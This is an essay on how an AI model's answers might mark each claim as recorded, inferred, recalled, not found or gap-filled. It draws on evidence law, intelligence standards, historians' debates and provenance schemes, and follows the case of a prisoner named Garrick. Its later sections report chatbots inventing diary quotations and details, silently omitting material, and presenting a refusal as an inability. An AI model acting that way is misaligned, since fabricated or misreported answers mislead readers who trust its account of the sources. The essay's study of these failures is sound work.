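Each step looks sound, but the conclusion is only slightly more likely to be true than false. Three independent steps at 0.8 each give the same figure. If the steps are not independent, the figure can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. It is highest when the steps are all true or all false together, perhaps because they depend on the same clerk. The original calculation also leaves out other ways he might have reached home, such as a transfer followed by a release.

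Separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion have the opposite effect. Three independent witnesses to the homecoming, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would raise even odds to 64 to 1, a probability of 0.98, compared with 0.8 for one witness alone. The word "inferred" covers both this case and the chain, so a reader would also need to know how many steps the inference took and whether those steps depend on each other. Some courts have been especially suspicious of chains. In *Nielsen v. City of Sarasota* (1960), the Florida Supreme Court let a civil jury build one inference on another only if the first excluded every other reasonable inference.

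The US Senate's intelligence committee found the same fault in the analysis that preceded the Iraq war. Its 2004 report used the term "layering" for when analysts based assessments on earlier judgements without carrying forward the uncertainty in them.

### How intelligence analysts label their claims

Under the American standards that followed, labelling is part of an analyst's job. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) requires reports to distinguish underlying information from assumptions and judgements. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgement is a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption explicitly when an argument hinges on it or when it fills an important gap in the information, and they should explain what would follow if it proved wrong.

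An analyst might write about Garrick as follows:

> The roll for January 1848 does not list Garrick. He had very likely left the gaol by then. We assume that the roll included men in the infirmary. If it did not, he may still have been inside.

The first sentence gives information, the second an assumption and the third a judgement, while the last states what depends on the assumption. The analyst could include the homecoming only by openly assuming it. The labels used for Garrick in earlier examples did not cover the claim about the infirmary, which is a premise rather than part of the story. A model that marks its inferences should also mark the assumptions behind them, because the reader most needs to check those.

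ICD 203 also distinguishes the likelihood of an event from confidence in the basis for a judgement, which people often confuse. Analysts express likelihood on a fixed scale, on which "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. They express confidence as a level, such as "high confidence", and may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

A companion directive, ICD 206, requires citations and calls for descriptions of anything that affects a source's quality, such as its access to the information, its possible bias or the age of what it supplied. For the register, an analyst would cite the page and might add that the clerk copied the date from the committal papers. Unlike Turkish speakers' use of *-DI* and *-mIş*, the directives keep the kind of support separate from the quality of the source.

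Checking whether analysts follow these standards is hard. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues had 15 people grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems against criteria taken from ICD 203. Individual graders agreed poorly with one another, even after training. Averages over several graders were much more reliable, and the paper recommends at least three per report. A single grader's finding that a report separates information from judgement is therefore weak evidence that it does.

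Readers have trouble with the likelihood scale too. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues gave 924 people statements that used its terms. Without help, 32 per cent of their interpretations matched the official ranges, compared with 66 per cent when the range appeared in brackets beside the term. Putting the ranges behind a link or in a pop-up made little difference. The experiment tested words for likelihood, so it does not show whether readers benefit from separating information from judgement.

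### What kind of statement a model makes

Courts have struggled to classify statements from machines. Roth begins with the case of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado. US border officers arrested him in 2003, and he maintained that he had been in Mexico at the time. An officer had entered satellite coordinates into Google Earth, which put a labelled marker north of the border. In 2015 an appeals court held that the marker would have been classic hearsay if a person had placed it by hand, but treated it much like physical evidence because a program had placed it.

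Roth objects that jurors can examine a bloodstained knife for themselves, but have to trust a machine's report as they would trust a witness. Roth calls the machine counterparts of the hearsay dangers "black box dangers". A machine's design may make it produce falsehoods, its output may be imprecise or ambiguous, or its analysis of the facts may be wrong.

Roth rejects some litigants' argument that the programmer is the real speaker, because someone who designs a machine to report events has not witnessed them and often cannot predict what the program will produce. An expert's opinion also depends on teachers and colleagues, but courts do not treat it as theirs. Roth would treat the machine as a source whose credibility is at issue, and would let the opposing side test it before trial with different inputs, see its earlier outputs and point out inconsistencies to the jury.

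Edward Cheng and Alex Nunn would instead divide evidence by whether a person or a standardised process produced it, with separate safeguards for each. In *Beyond Cross-Examination*, Roth answers that most evidence mixes the two. A DNA report, for example, comes from machines, laboratory protocols and an analyst's decision to depart from the protocol. Coleman (2026) reports in *Human Confrontation* that Sherman Clark goes further than Cheng and Nunn and considers it a mistake to define what algorithms do as testimony at all. Coleman argues that a defendant has a right to face a human accuser, so prosecutors who use a machine's accusation should have to produce a person who can answer for it, even if the machine is perfectly reliable.

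The sharpest disagreement with Roth concerns hearsay. Roth opposes extending the hearsay rule to machines because the rule relies on oaths and cross-examination, and because it already excludes much useful evidence. Jeffrey Bellin proposes that extension in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Bellin points out that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, although the officer usually could not repeat the same accusation from a person. If the hearsay rule covered machines, courts could use its existing exceptions to decide which machine statements to admit. This would close the gap, but many exceptions rest on assumptions about people. One is that people seldom make damaging admissions without reason, which does not apply to a model because it has no comparable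 interests for an admission to damage.

Classifying each claim in a model's answer separately is more useful for marking. When a model copies the register's date, it is close to what Roth calls a conduit for someone else's assertion. When it infers a release from the missing name, it acts as an expert and should show its grounds. A recalled claim resembles an expert's general knowledge, but an expert can usually name a book or explain where the knowledge came from. A court would exclude the homecoming as speculation if the cousin offered it.

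### Proposed Rule 707

In May 2025 the Advisory Committee recommended publishing a new rule on machine-generated evidence for comment (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2025). It was concerned that a party could avoid the tests for expert testimony by offering a program's conclusion without an expert, perhaps through an employee who had only run the program. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces the text published that August. Under that text, machine output that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702, with an exception for simple scientific instruments.

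The proposal drew more than 70 written comments and testimony at two hearings, according to the agenda of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department wrote that the rule would "serve little purpose" because existing rules already cover such evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Many commenters on both sides thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

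The committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require advance notice. Under the new draft, a party ordinarily needs an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the output, but can use other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in exceptional circumstances. Under the draft note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, courts should usually find that the party has not shown it to be reliable, though a low error rate in validation studies could overcome this.

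On 7 May 2026 the Advisory Committee decided not to publish the new draft yet and to consult technology experts in the autumn. Its parent body, the Standing Committee, met on 3 and 4 June. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes the outcome as sending the rule back for revision and further study, although the Advisory Committee's report had already recommended no action. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says a symposium on whether the rule is needed was scheduled for October. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. No version is in force, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that none could take effect for more than three years.

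### Excluding a claim and marking it

A court's classification of evidence has consequences that a language model's mark does not. A judge can keep a statement from the jury, and an opponent motivated to find faults in it can question the witness. Someone reading a chatbot's answer sees the claim however the model marks it, usually with no opponent to challenge it. Questioning the model is a poor substitute for cross-examination because its explanation is also generated text.

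The nearest legal counterpart to a mark is an instruction to the jury. One suggested in the draft note to Rule 707 would warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable simply because a machine produced it. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies of a stronger instruction, to disregard evidence altogether, and found that the evidence still influenced mock jurors' verdicts, though jurors complied better when the judge gave a reason. Readers of a marked answer may likewise remember Garrick's homecoming and forget that the model supplied it. Where such a mistake would do serious harm, the model can leave the sentence out, as a judge would exclude the cousin's testimony.

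## How historians and editors treat gaps in the record

A judge can exclude the cousin's guess about Thomas Garrick's homecoming and still decide the case, but a historian writing Garrick's life must either leave the gap in the story open or fill it in a way that readers can follow. Historians and editors of ancient texts have long argued about how to do this honestly.

### Where silences come from

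An *archival silence* is the absence of people or events from the surviving record, often because of who made and kept it. In *Silencing the Past*, Trouillot (1995) traced such silences to four moments: when people make sources, when archives assemble them, when writers retrieve facts from the archives for a narrative, and when later generations decide which narratives matter. Garrick could drop out at any of them. The clerk's register had a column for Garrick's date of entry but none for who was waiting at home. The county kept the register, but nobody kept his wife's letters. A historian of prisons might count inmates from the register without mentioning him, and readers might not regard one labourer's return as part of the history of 1847.

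Trouillot thought of silence as something people do. Overland's *Silencing the past* (2020) quotes his description of it as "an active and transitive process". One of his cases is Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an African-born colonel in the Haitian Revolution. A rival, Henry Christophe, had him killed and later, as king, built a palace called Sans Souci near where he died. Historians usually trace the name to Frederick the Great's palace at Potsdam, and the colonel, unlike Christophe's palace, has largely been forgotten.

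Trouillot still distinguishes history from fiction. He imagines publishing a story in which American troops massacre five hundred Gypsies in a German prison, and citing documents he has made up. The result would be a fake because, unlike a novel, a historical account claims to be true. A model that adds Garrick's homecoming to a summary of two documents does not intend to deceive, but its reader is in much the same position as the reader of the fake.

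### When silence is evidence

An argument from silence concludes that something did not happen because no document mentions it. In 1966 John Lange set out three conditions for such an argument: a surviving document does not mention the event, its author meant to list every event of that kind, and the author would not have overlooked this one. Lange thought the silence was only suggestive even then.

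The January roll is a good candidate for an argument from silence because a roll is meant to list everyone, but a preface is a bad one. In 1103 the Chinese monk Changlu Zongze wrote a code of rules for monasteries. Neither his biographers nor a contemporary who wrote a preface to his collected writings mentioned the code, but a copy survives in which Zongze identifies himself as the author.

How much a silence proves depends on how likely a record would be to turn up if the event had happened. Call that chance *d*, and let *p* be the probability of the event before anyone looks. If nobody has forged a record of something that didn't happen, then

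P(event | no record found) = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*).

Suppose the historian starts with even odds that Garrick was still in the gaol in January 1848. If the roll lists nine prisoners in ten, the absence of his name lowers the probability to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9 per cent. Suppose the odds are also even that he went home, and that a labourer's return leaves a findable trace only one time in ten. Searching and finding nothing lowers that probability only to 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or about 47 per cent, so the historian learns almost nothing from the search.

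Trouillot's moments help to explain why *d* can be so low. Someone has to make a record, someone has to keep it, and the searcher has to find it. If the chances of these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, they multiply to 0.1. The chances also vary between people. A magistrate's journey home might leave a findable trace nine times in ten, and anyone who applied that figure to Garrick would conclude from the lack of a record that he almost certainly never went home. The same mistake applied to a whole county would make the lives of the poor seem less eventful than they were.

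A language model's search is often the weak step. The document may exist only on paper, or the search system may miss it, so "I found no record" and "no record exists" need different labels.

### Martin Guerre's wife

In 1548 a peasant named Martin Guerre left his wife, Bertrande de Rols, and their village of Artigat in southern France. Eight years later an impostor named Arnaud du Tilh arrived claiming to be Martin, and Bertrande lived with him for more than three years. In 1560 a court in Toulouse was close to accepting his story when the real Martin appeared in court with a wooden leg. One of the judges, Jean de Coras, published an account of the case, but the full testimony has not survived.

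In *The Return of Martin Guerre* (1983), the historian Natalie Zemon Davis argues that Martin's wife, Bertrande, knew that Arnaud was an impostor. He may have fooled her at first, but once he was in her bed she "must have realized the difference", and from then on she helped him to become her husband. Davis says in her introduction that the book is "in part my invention", though "held tightly in check by the voices of the past", and she often writes "perhaps" or "may have".

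Robert Finlay attacked this reading in the *American Historical Review* in 1988. He argued that Bertrande is the victim of a fraud in the sources, and that Davis invented the willing partner in her book. In his view, speculation should give way to the documents, and Davis had let it override them.

Davis replied in the same issue. She argued that Coras had purposes of his own, and that his account has doubts and contradictions that readers miss if they take it literally. A wife who admitted to knowing would have risked prosecution, so Bertrande had good reason to appear deceived. Davis had combined Coras's text with evidence about the lives and values of village women of the time, and looked for the most plausible explanation of it all.

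Finlay and Davis disagree about whether the record has a gap. Finlay thinks the sources show what Bertrande knew, while Davis thinks they record what a court accepted and leave that question open. Labelling Davis's conclusion as inferred would help readers at the crucial sentence. A warning in the introduction does not show which later sentences it covers, and "must have" sounds close to certain, even though the conclusion depends on an assumption about what any wife would notice. The label would not end the dispute, since both historians could accept it and still disagree about whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

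### Critical fabulation

Saidiya Hartman, a scholar of African American literature and history, writes about people for whom far less evidence survives. Her essay "Venus in Two Acts" (2008) is about two girls who died on a British slave ship. A London court tried the captain for their murder in 1792 and acquitted him. One of the girls appears in the record as Venus, and it contains almost nothing else about her.

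Hartman considered writing a scene in which the girls were friends and comforted each other. She decided against it, and admits that she had wanted to console herself. She proposes instead a method called *critical fabulation*, in which the writer rearranges the elements of the surviving story and retells it from disputed points of view, to imagine what might have happened without claiming that it did. The method requires restraint, which she describes as "the refusal to fill in the gaps and provide closure".

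Her later book *Wayward Lives, Beautiful Experiments* (2019) goes further into the thoughts of young Black women in New York and Philadelphia around 1900. In a note on method, Hartman explains that the people and events are real and that she has speculated beyond the documents, and she lists her sources in endnotes. But she deliberately merges her voice with her characters' voices in the narration, so readers often can't tell from a sentence alone whether a document supports it.

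A historian who shares Finlay's views would object to Hartman's approach. Her defenders can answer that the files come from slave traders, police and social workers, and that a writer who states only what these people recorded repeats their choices about whose lives mattered. Stephen Best raises a different objection in *None Like Us* (2018), questioning whether scholars of slavery should make recovering a lost past their task at all.

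### A test with artificial gaps

*Critical Confabulation* takes its name from Hartman's method and tries to automate part of it. The researchers asked whether language models could propose plausible events in the lives of people whom archives had neglected. Nobody can check a guess about an unrecorded event, so the researchers hid documented events from the models.

They started from the Black Writing and Thought Collection, 20,686 documents from the early 1700s to modern times. To keep the models from relying on memorized answers, they searched for the collection's sentences in the public training data of OLMo-2, a family of open models, and dropped the documents with a hundred or more matches, a fifth of the total. From the rest they chose 156 people who appeared in at least three documents but rarely or never in the training data. OpenAI's o3 turned the documents about each person into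 a timeline of one-sentence events, typically six.

The researchers then hid one event in a timeline, gave a model the other events and the date range of the missing one, and asked for the missing sentence. A separate program measured how similar the guess was, as a story, to the hidden sentence, and any guess above a set threshold counted as correct. The researchers chose the threshold that best matched the judgements of one history undergraduate, whom they had told to assess similarity and not historical accuracy.

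GPT-5 chat scored highest, at 59.7 per cent, and most models scored below 50. On average, the models' guesses matched 44.8 per cent of the events about a job or position, but only 24.9 per cent of those about a belief or a change of mind. The models also tended to fail on the same events, and 38.5 per cent of events were missed by at least 15 of the 19 models. Newer models may well score higher.

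The best-scoring prompt instructed the model to "commit confidently to bold, creative inference" where evidence was sparse. It also asked for a single sentence with no commentary, so the model's guesses were not marked as guesses. That suits a test of guessing, but it is far less restrained than Hartman's approach. The paper envisages a workflow that offers scholars several possibilities, but leaves safeguards and provenance tracking to future work.

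### Why a good guess is not a record

A score of 59.7 per cent does not mean that a guess about a real gap has a 60 per cent chance of being true. A guess can pass the threshold if it has the gist of an event but gets details wrong, and the undergraduate noticed that the model often misdated events. Somebody had also written down the hidden events, and an archive had kept them. Events that left no trace may be of a different kind and harder to guess. In a real gap, the historian has no hidden sentence to check guesses against, so cannot tell which ones are good.

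A guess is still a guess even if it perfectly matches what happened. Suppose a model adds that Garrick went home, and he did. The model wrote this because released prisoners in stories usually go home, and it would have written the same sentence if he had drowned on the way. The register entry is different because his arrival helped cause it. If he had arrived on 10 March, the clerk would probably have written "10 March".

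A guess can lead someone to a record. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) describes an anonymous sketchbook at Yale from an 1808 journey between Montreal and Lake Superior. Humphries, a Canadian historian, had tried for years to identify the artist. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra proposed a name in 22 minutes and pointed to a little-known source that it predicted would confirm the name.

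Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) describes the steps. A fur trader's diary mentions that the Viscount of Chabot, a French aristocrat, left Montreal for the interior in June 1808, which fits the dates in the sketchbook. A footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis led the model to Chabot's own travel diary, held on microfilm. Humphries ordered copies, and the handwriting and dates matched. In the entry for 18 June, Chabot wrote that he had reached Fort St Joseph and made a sketch. A picture in the sketchbook is drawn from the same viewpoint.

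Anthropic's Fable 5.2 also named Chabot, in about 35 minutes, but did not find the diary, so only the other answer gave Humphries a document that could prove it wrong. The attribution now has much better support, but it is still an inferred claim because Chabot's diary does not identify the book at Yale. The claim that Chabot sketched the fort is a recorded one.

### Brackets for broken stones

Editors of inscriptions meet gaps constantly and mark them letter by letter. Scholars agreed on a common set of signs at a meeting in Leiden in 1931. To see how these *Leiden conventions* work, imagine that a copy of the Latin inscription on the Pantheon in Rome turned up on a broken slab. An editor might print it like this:

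> M(arcus) Agrip[pa] L(uci) f(ilius) co(n)s(ul) teṛtium [.....]

| In the edition | On the stone |
|---|---|
| M(arcus) | Only the M is there. The editor has expanded the abbreviation. |
| Agrip[pa] | The last two letters have gone. The editor has restored them. |
| teṛtium | The *r* is damaged and, without the context, could be another letter. |
| [.....] | About five letters have gone. The editor has not restored them. |

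The line means "Marcus Agrippa, son of Lucius, consul for the third time", and the verb is missing. The verb on the Pantheon is *fecit* ("built"), which has five letters and would fit the gap, while *restituit* ("restored") would be too long. An editor confident of the verb would print it inside square brackets, and another scholar who disagreed could remove it and start again from the surviving text.

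The conventions separate what is on the stone from what the editor added, but they show less clearly why the editor added it. Square brackets enclose the *pa* of Agrippa, an inference hardly anyone would doubt, but also whole clauses that an editor composed to suggest the likely sense, which may be closer to gap-filling. The historian Ernst Badian warned in 1989 against "history from square brackets", in which scholars build arguments on words that only a modern editor wrote.

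Aeneas, a Google DeepMind model that Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, proposes and ranks restorations for Latin inscriptions. Trained on about 177,000 inscriptions, it also estimates a text's date and place of origin and retrieves similar inscriptions. In tests on known texts with some letters hidden, its top 20 suggestions included the right restoration 73 per cent of the time for gaps of up to ten letters. The figure fell to 58 per cent when the model was not given the gap's length. This test is stricter than the one in *Critical Confabulation* because the letters had to match, but more lenient because the model had 20 tries.

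Assael and colleagues also ran a study with 23 historians. The similar inscriptions gave them a useful starting point in 90 per cent of cases, and historians working with Aeneas restored texts better than historians or Aeneas did alone. Roman inscriptions suit this approach because they repeat formulas, so a gap after "consul for the third time" has few likely fillings, while a gap in Garrick's life has a great many. The historian can also look up the similar inscriptions and judge whether they support the restoration, which still belongs in square brackets.

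### What a model leaves out

Brackets work for gaps that somebody has noticed. Historians who use language models report that answers can look complete when they are not.

*The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026) describes a project that uses a model to transcribe nineteenth-century registers from the royal prison in Havana. The model reads the handwriting quickly and mostly accurately. It typically errs by leaving something out, such as a note in the margin, a second offence or the line that records a prisoner's death. A reader who checks the transcription against the page will catch an invented detail, but can confirm every transcribed line without noticing that another is missing.

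The project makes two independent readings of each page and records confidence for each field of an entry. Its database has separate fields for what was on the page and what the reader inferred, with the evidence for the inference attached. Comparing the readings reveals an omission only if one of them contains the missing line, and two runs of the same model may both miss it. Historians make any decisions that would change the meaning of a record.

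When the project asked for biographies of prisoners, the models also produced stories of adversity, striving and redemption, whatever the prompt. The registers more often record new offences, transfers, fever and what Sanjurjo calls "release without comment". Garrick's return to his family would fit the models' pattern well.

In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Sand (2026) found a similar tendency to fall back on the familiar story. Sand asked three chatbots what a Japanese schoolgirl had written about Saipan in her wartime diary, which her family printed privately and is not online. The girl spent the war in the Japanese countryside and read about the battle in a newspaper. Gemini Pro said she was a typist on the island and gave her diary an opening line that comes from a soldier's diary. ChatGPT invented quotations. Most English writing that connects Japan with Saipan is about the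 battle, so both filled the gap with the most common material. DeepSeek correctly answered that there were no "widely known public records" of the diary, without denying that it existed. Sand asked each chatbot about only one diary, so the comparison does not rank them.

Waddington (2026), in *The Presence of Absence*, describes asking four leading models in June 2025 to explain effective forest management. All four left out Indigenous practices, which mainstream environmental research covers extensively, and a newer model did the same in March 2026. When Waddington asked why, the models produced an apology and the missing material, so they could have included it from the start. They produced a reason, which was also generated text, only when Waddington asked again.

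Waddington traces such omissions to the training data, which is an archive with its own silences. For example, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, trained a model only on texts from 1800 to 1875. Masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones in these texts by five to one, and parliamentary and legal documents make up 37 per cent of the collection. Readers may also be unable to recognise a model's additions by their style. Two humanities scholars mistook about 40 per cent of genuine Victorian excerpts for the model's work, though two readers are too few to generalise from.

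Answers can also change from one session to the next. Waddington was studying *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book of 1938, when ChatGPT supplied a reference to it in Goebbels's diary. The entry was real, but ChatGPT's answer in a later session was that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. Someone who saw only the second answer might have taken it as evidence that no such entry existed. In another case, a chatbot given a link to a well-known Nuremberg exhibit replied that it did not have the capacity to help. Waddington reads this as a refusal presented as an inability, which creates a gap and gives the wrong reason for it. These are single sessions that a historian picked out as failures, so they do not show how often such failures happen.

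Marks on sentences cannot show what a text leaves out, because an omission has no sentence to mark. An editor can print five dots for letters missing from a stone because the stone's edge and the width of the missing piece let the editor estimate how much text is lost. In Sanjurjo's database, an empty field for a prisoner's fate is also easy to see. Omissions are harder to see in a margin note, which has no fields, or in an essay on forests, which has no fixed list of what it should include.

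Suppose the clerk had written "died 9 June" beside Garrick's name and the model had skipped it. The model could still mark his entry as recorded and his release as inferred, and both marks would be right for the text it had. The historian would believe that Garrick was probably released, and someone would have to go back to the page to discover otherwise.

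## Choosing labels and applying them to each claim

A single sentence in a model's answer can contain several claims with different support, so a labeller, whether a person or a program, has to split the answer into claims before marking it. The labeller then replaces pronouns with names, identifies what supports each claim, chooses a label, and records the source and any reasoning.

Suppose the admissions register also gives Thomas Garrick's occupation and age. A model with the register and the January roll writes a longer answer:

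> Thomas Garrick, a labourer aged 29, entered the gaol on 3 March 1847. He was born in 1817 or 1818. Typhus was widespread in England that year. His name is not on the roll for January 1848, so the gaol had released him. He went home to his family, who had a labourer's wage again.

### Splitting the answer into claims

Deciding how finely to split a sentence into claims is hard. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York. It contains one claim about each state, but a labeller could also extract "California exists". In one of their tests, four programs produced between 7,420 and 27,717 claims from the same 396 chatbot answers. Reporting that 80 per cent of an answer's claims are recorded therefore means little unless the reader knows how the labeller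 split the answer.

For marking, a labeller can stop splitting claims when a further split would not change the label or the source. Garrick's date of entry and his age are worth separating, even though they appear on the same line of the register, because the clerk could see for himself that Garrick arrived that day but probably had to take Garrick's word for his age. "He went home to his family" could be split into two claims, that he had a family and that he went to them, but neither has any support, so one claim is enough.

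*TriQua* (2026), a fact-checking method, includes instructions to keep negating words such as "not" inside the claim's verb phrase. Otherwise, "his name is not on the roll" might become a claim that his name is on it, with the "not" stored elsewhere.

Each claim must also make sense alone. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) points out that splitting a sentence makes it smaller, but making each part intelligible adds information. In a simple case from *CREDENCE* (2026), a program flags "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921" and replaces "He" with "Albert Einstein". "That year" in Garrick's answer is harder to replace, because the nearest date is 1817 or 1818 but the phrase presumably refers to 1847.

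Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's program, resolves such a phrase only if a group of readers would probably agree on its meaning. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence. Dropping it suits fact-checking, but readers of a marked answer still see the sentence, so the model should rewrite it with the year. Claimify usually puts added context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", to mark it as less reliable than the rest.

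Splitting an answer into claims can also introduce errors. The original text entailed 99 per cent of the claims Claimify extracted, but only 89 per cent of those from another method, DnD, so about one in nine labels on DnD's claims would apply to a claim the answer did not support.

### Labelling the result

Garrick's answer needs the four labels from earlier examples and a fifth, "not found", for the result of a search.

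| | Claim | Label | Source or premises | Reasoning and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Garrick entered the gaol on 3 March 1847. | Recorded | Register, entry for that date | None |
| 2 | Garrick was a labourer aged 29. | Recorded | Same entry, probably on Garrick's word | None |
| 3 | Garrick was born in 1817 or 1818. | Inferred | Claims 1 and 2 | Subtracts his age from the date |
| 4 | Typhus was widespread in England in 1847. | Recalled | No source at hand | None |
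| 5 | Garrick's name is not on the January 1848 roll. | Not found | Every page of the roll | Search included similar spellings |
| 6 | The gaol had released Garrick by then. | Inferred | Claims 1 and 5 | Assumes a complete roll and no death, escape or transfer |
| 7 | Garrick went home to his family. | Gap-filled | None | Assumes claim 6 |
| 8 | The family had a labourer's wage again. | Gap-filled | Claims 2 and 7 | Assumes he found work |

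The hardest choice is between "inferred" and "gap-filled", and a strict logical test doesn't settle it. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a study of how models reason about space, calls a claim "supported" if it follows from the evidence and a set of permitted rules, "contradictory" if its negation follows, and "unknown" if neither follows. Garrick's birth year is supported, given his age. His release and his homecoming are both unknown, because the documents are also consistent with his death in the gaol.

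A weaker test is whether the sources make a claim more likely, and the labeller should apply it only to what the claim adds. The roll does make a homecoming slightly more likely, since a man in gaol is not at home, but that is support for his having left. Once we take the release as given, the documents add nothing:

P(home | released, documents) = P(home | released).

Neither document makes his home a more likely destination than a lodging house or a ship. If the model found a study showing that most labourers released from that gaol returned to their parishes, it could relabel the homecoming as an inference, with the study as a premise. Requiring the labeller to name a premise for every inference helps keep guesses out of that category.

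### What three machine schemes can express

In *TROVE*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) link each sentence of a text to the source sentences it is based on and give each link one of four labels. The label is *quotation* if the sentence copies all or part of the source, *compression* if it condenses the source, and *inference* if it follows from the source. *Others* covers relations such as negation and contradiction. Unlike the labels in Garrick's table, these show whether a sentence repeats a source's exact words or summarizes them.

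But every TROVE label describes a link to a source sentence, and the homecoming has no source sentence. An annotator could leave it unlinked, but then it would be indistinguishable from a recalled claim. The annotator could instead label it an inference, because the annotation guide counts "expansion" as inference and includes adding new details under that term. The homecoming would then have the same label as the release. The dataset does not test this problem because its texts come from existing public collections and, according to Zhu and colleagues, contain no hallucinations. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the labels for training and drops "others" as rare and vague.

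Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes a format for claims by AI agents in regulated fields such as lending and insurance. It has four types of claim, each with its own check:

- For a *measurement*, a program fetches the record and compares the value.
- For a *citation*, it fetches the source and looks for the quoted passage.
- For an *inference*, it applies a named rule to the listed premises again.
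- For an *analogy*, it recalculates how similar the case is to a reference case.

In Kadaboina's main example, an agent decides that an insurance applicant qualifies for "tier 2" pricing. The agent lists three premises, including a credit score of at least 700 and three years without a claim, and names the version of the rule it applied. An auditor can repeat the step, but doing so does not show that the rule is sensible or that the underlying records are genuine. If a language model applies the rule, repeating the step may also give a different result.

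Kadaboina derives the four types from the Nyāya school of classical Indian epistemology, which recognised perception, inference, comparison and testimony as means of valid knowledge (*pramāṇa* in Sanskrit). These are all ways of knowing something, so the format has no type for gap-filling, where a model supplies something that nobody knows. A model could present Garrick's homecoming as an analogy with other released prisoners. If the model records no similarity score, the check returns "verified" whenever the program can calculate one, however low. Kadaboina advises regulated users to require a recorded score.

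*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) examines numbers that AI agents take from US company filings. A number is *reported* if the agent copied it and *computed* if the agent calculated it, in which case the record includes the formula and a source for each input. The record also states which entity, concept, period, unit and scope the number refers to. These details matter because a number copied correctly from a filing can still be the wrong one. For example, when asked how many shares in a games company the Point72 group held, GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which was the holding of one member firm listed in a filing. The group held 2,854,645.

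Errors of this kind, in which the number matches the source but refers to the wrong thing, made up 68 to 82 per cent of the failing claims from the three agents tested. The range is 54 to 72 per cent if cases where correct arithmetic gave the wrong figure are excluded. A "recorded" label beside 256 would have reassured the reader that the number matched the source, when the error was in what it referred to. The labeller should check that 29 is Garrick's age and not that of the man on the next line.

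The three schemes would probably treat Garrick's claims as follows.

| Claim | TROVE | Pramāṇa | NumTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of entry | Quotation | Measurement or citation | Reported |
| Birth year | Inference | Inference | Computed |
| Typhus in 1847 | No label | No type | Not a number |
| Name not on the roll | No label | No type | Not a number |
| Release | Inference | Inference | Not a number |
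| Homecoming | No label, or inference | No type, or analogy | Not a number |

A label for guesses can change how readers interpret most of a program's correct answers. The program in *Reading Is Not Leaking* answers questions about the private affairs of 16 invented companies from their public records. It grades each answer from L3, where a recorded rule reproduces the answer from exact pieces of evidence, down to L0, a guess at the usual answer. Of its 512 correct answers, 465 were L0 and would have looked like findings from the records without that label.

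### Hard cases

Some schemes give a sentence of mixed status a single label. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which sorts sentences into factual statements, the author's own views and filler, tells the labeller to choose the dominant function. Under that rule, "Garrick, who missed his children, entered the gaol on 3 March" would be labelled as recorded, even though the children are invented. Splitting the sentence avoids this. If an interface can mark only whole sentences, a sentence with any gap-filled part should be marked as gap-filled, because rechecking a recorded date does less harm than believing in invented children.

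A paraphrase becomes an inference when it claims more than the source does. Suppose the register gives Garrick's offence as "stealing a coat". "The register lists his offence as theft" paraphrases the entry, but "Garrick stole a coat" is an inference, because the clerk may have copied a charge that no jury had yet considered. The labeller can ask whether the sentence could be false even if the source is correct. If it could, it is not a recorded claim.

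TROVE's main definitions put paraphrase under compression, but its annotation guide puts it under quotation. When GPT-4o labelled the links after a search for likely source sentences, it labelled 311 of 672 inferences as compression, so a reader would have taken those conclusions for summaries of the source.

The wage in claim 8 follows fairly well from the homecoming, but the homecoming is gap-filled. Labeling the wage "inferred" would lead the reader to check the reasoning when the problem is the premise, and would let a model turn one invention into a page of inferences. A conclusion that needs a gap-filled premise should therefore be labeled gap-filled too, but it can stay inferred if it has enough support without that premise. A recalled premise is less of a problem because the reader can look it up, so an inference may use claim 4 as long as the record lists that claim as recalled.

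Annotators disagree about recalled claims when they compare a text with a document. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), which labels 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries, adds an "out-dependent" category for sentences that require outside knowledge to check, and a substantial share of the sentences fell into it. Recalled claims are still hard to tell from gap-filled ones, because neither has a source. An annotator can ask whether a reference work would be likely to cover the subject. Histories of the 1840s discuss typhus, for example, but are unlikely to discuss Garrick's journey home. This test is only a rough guide, because a model can also invent the kind of event that reference works cover, such as an epidemic.

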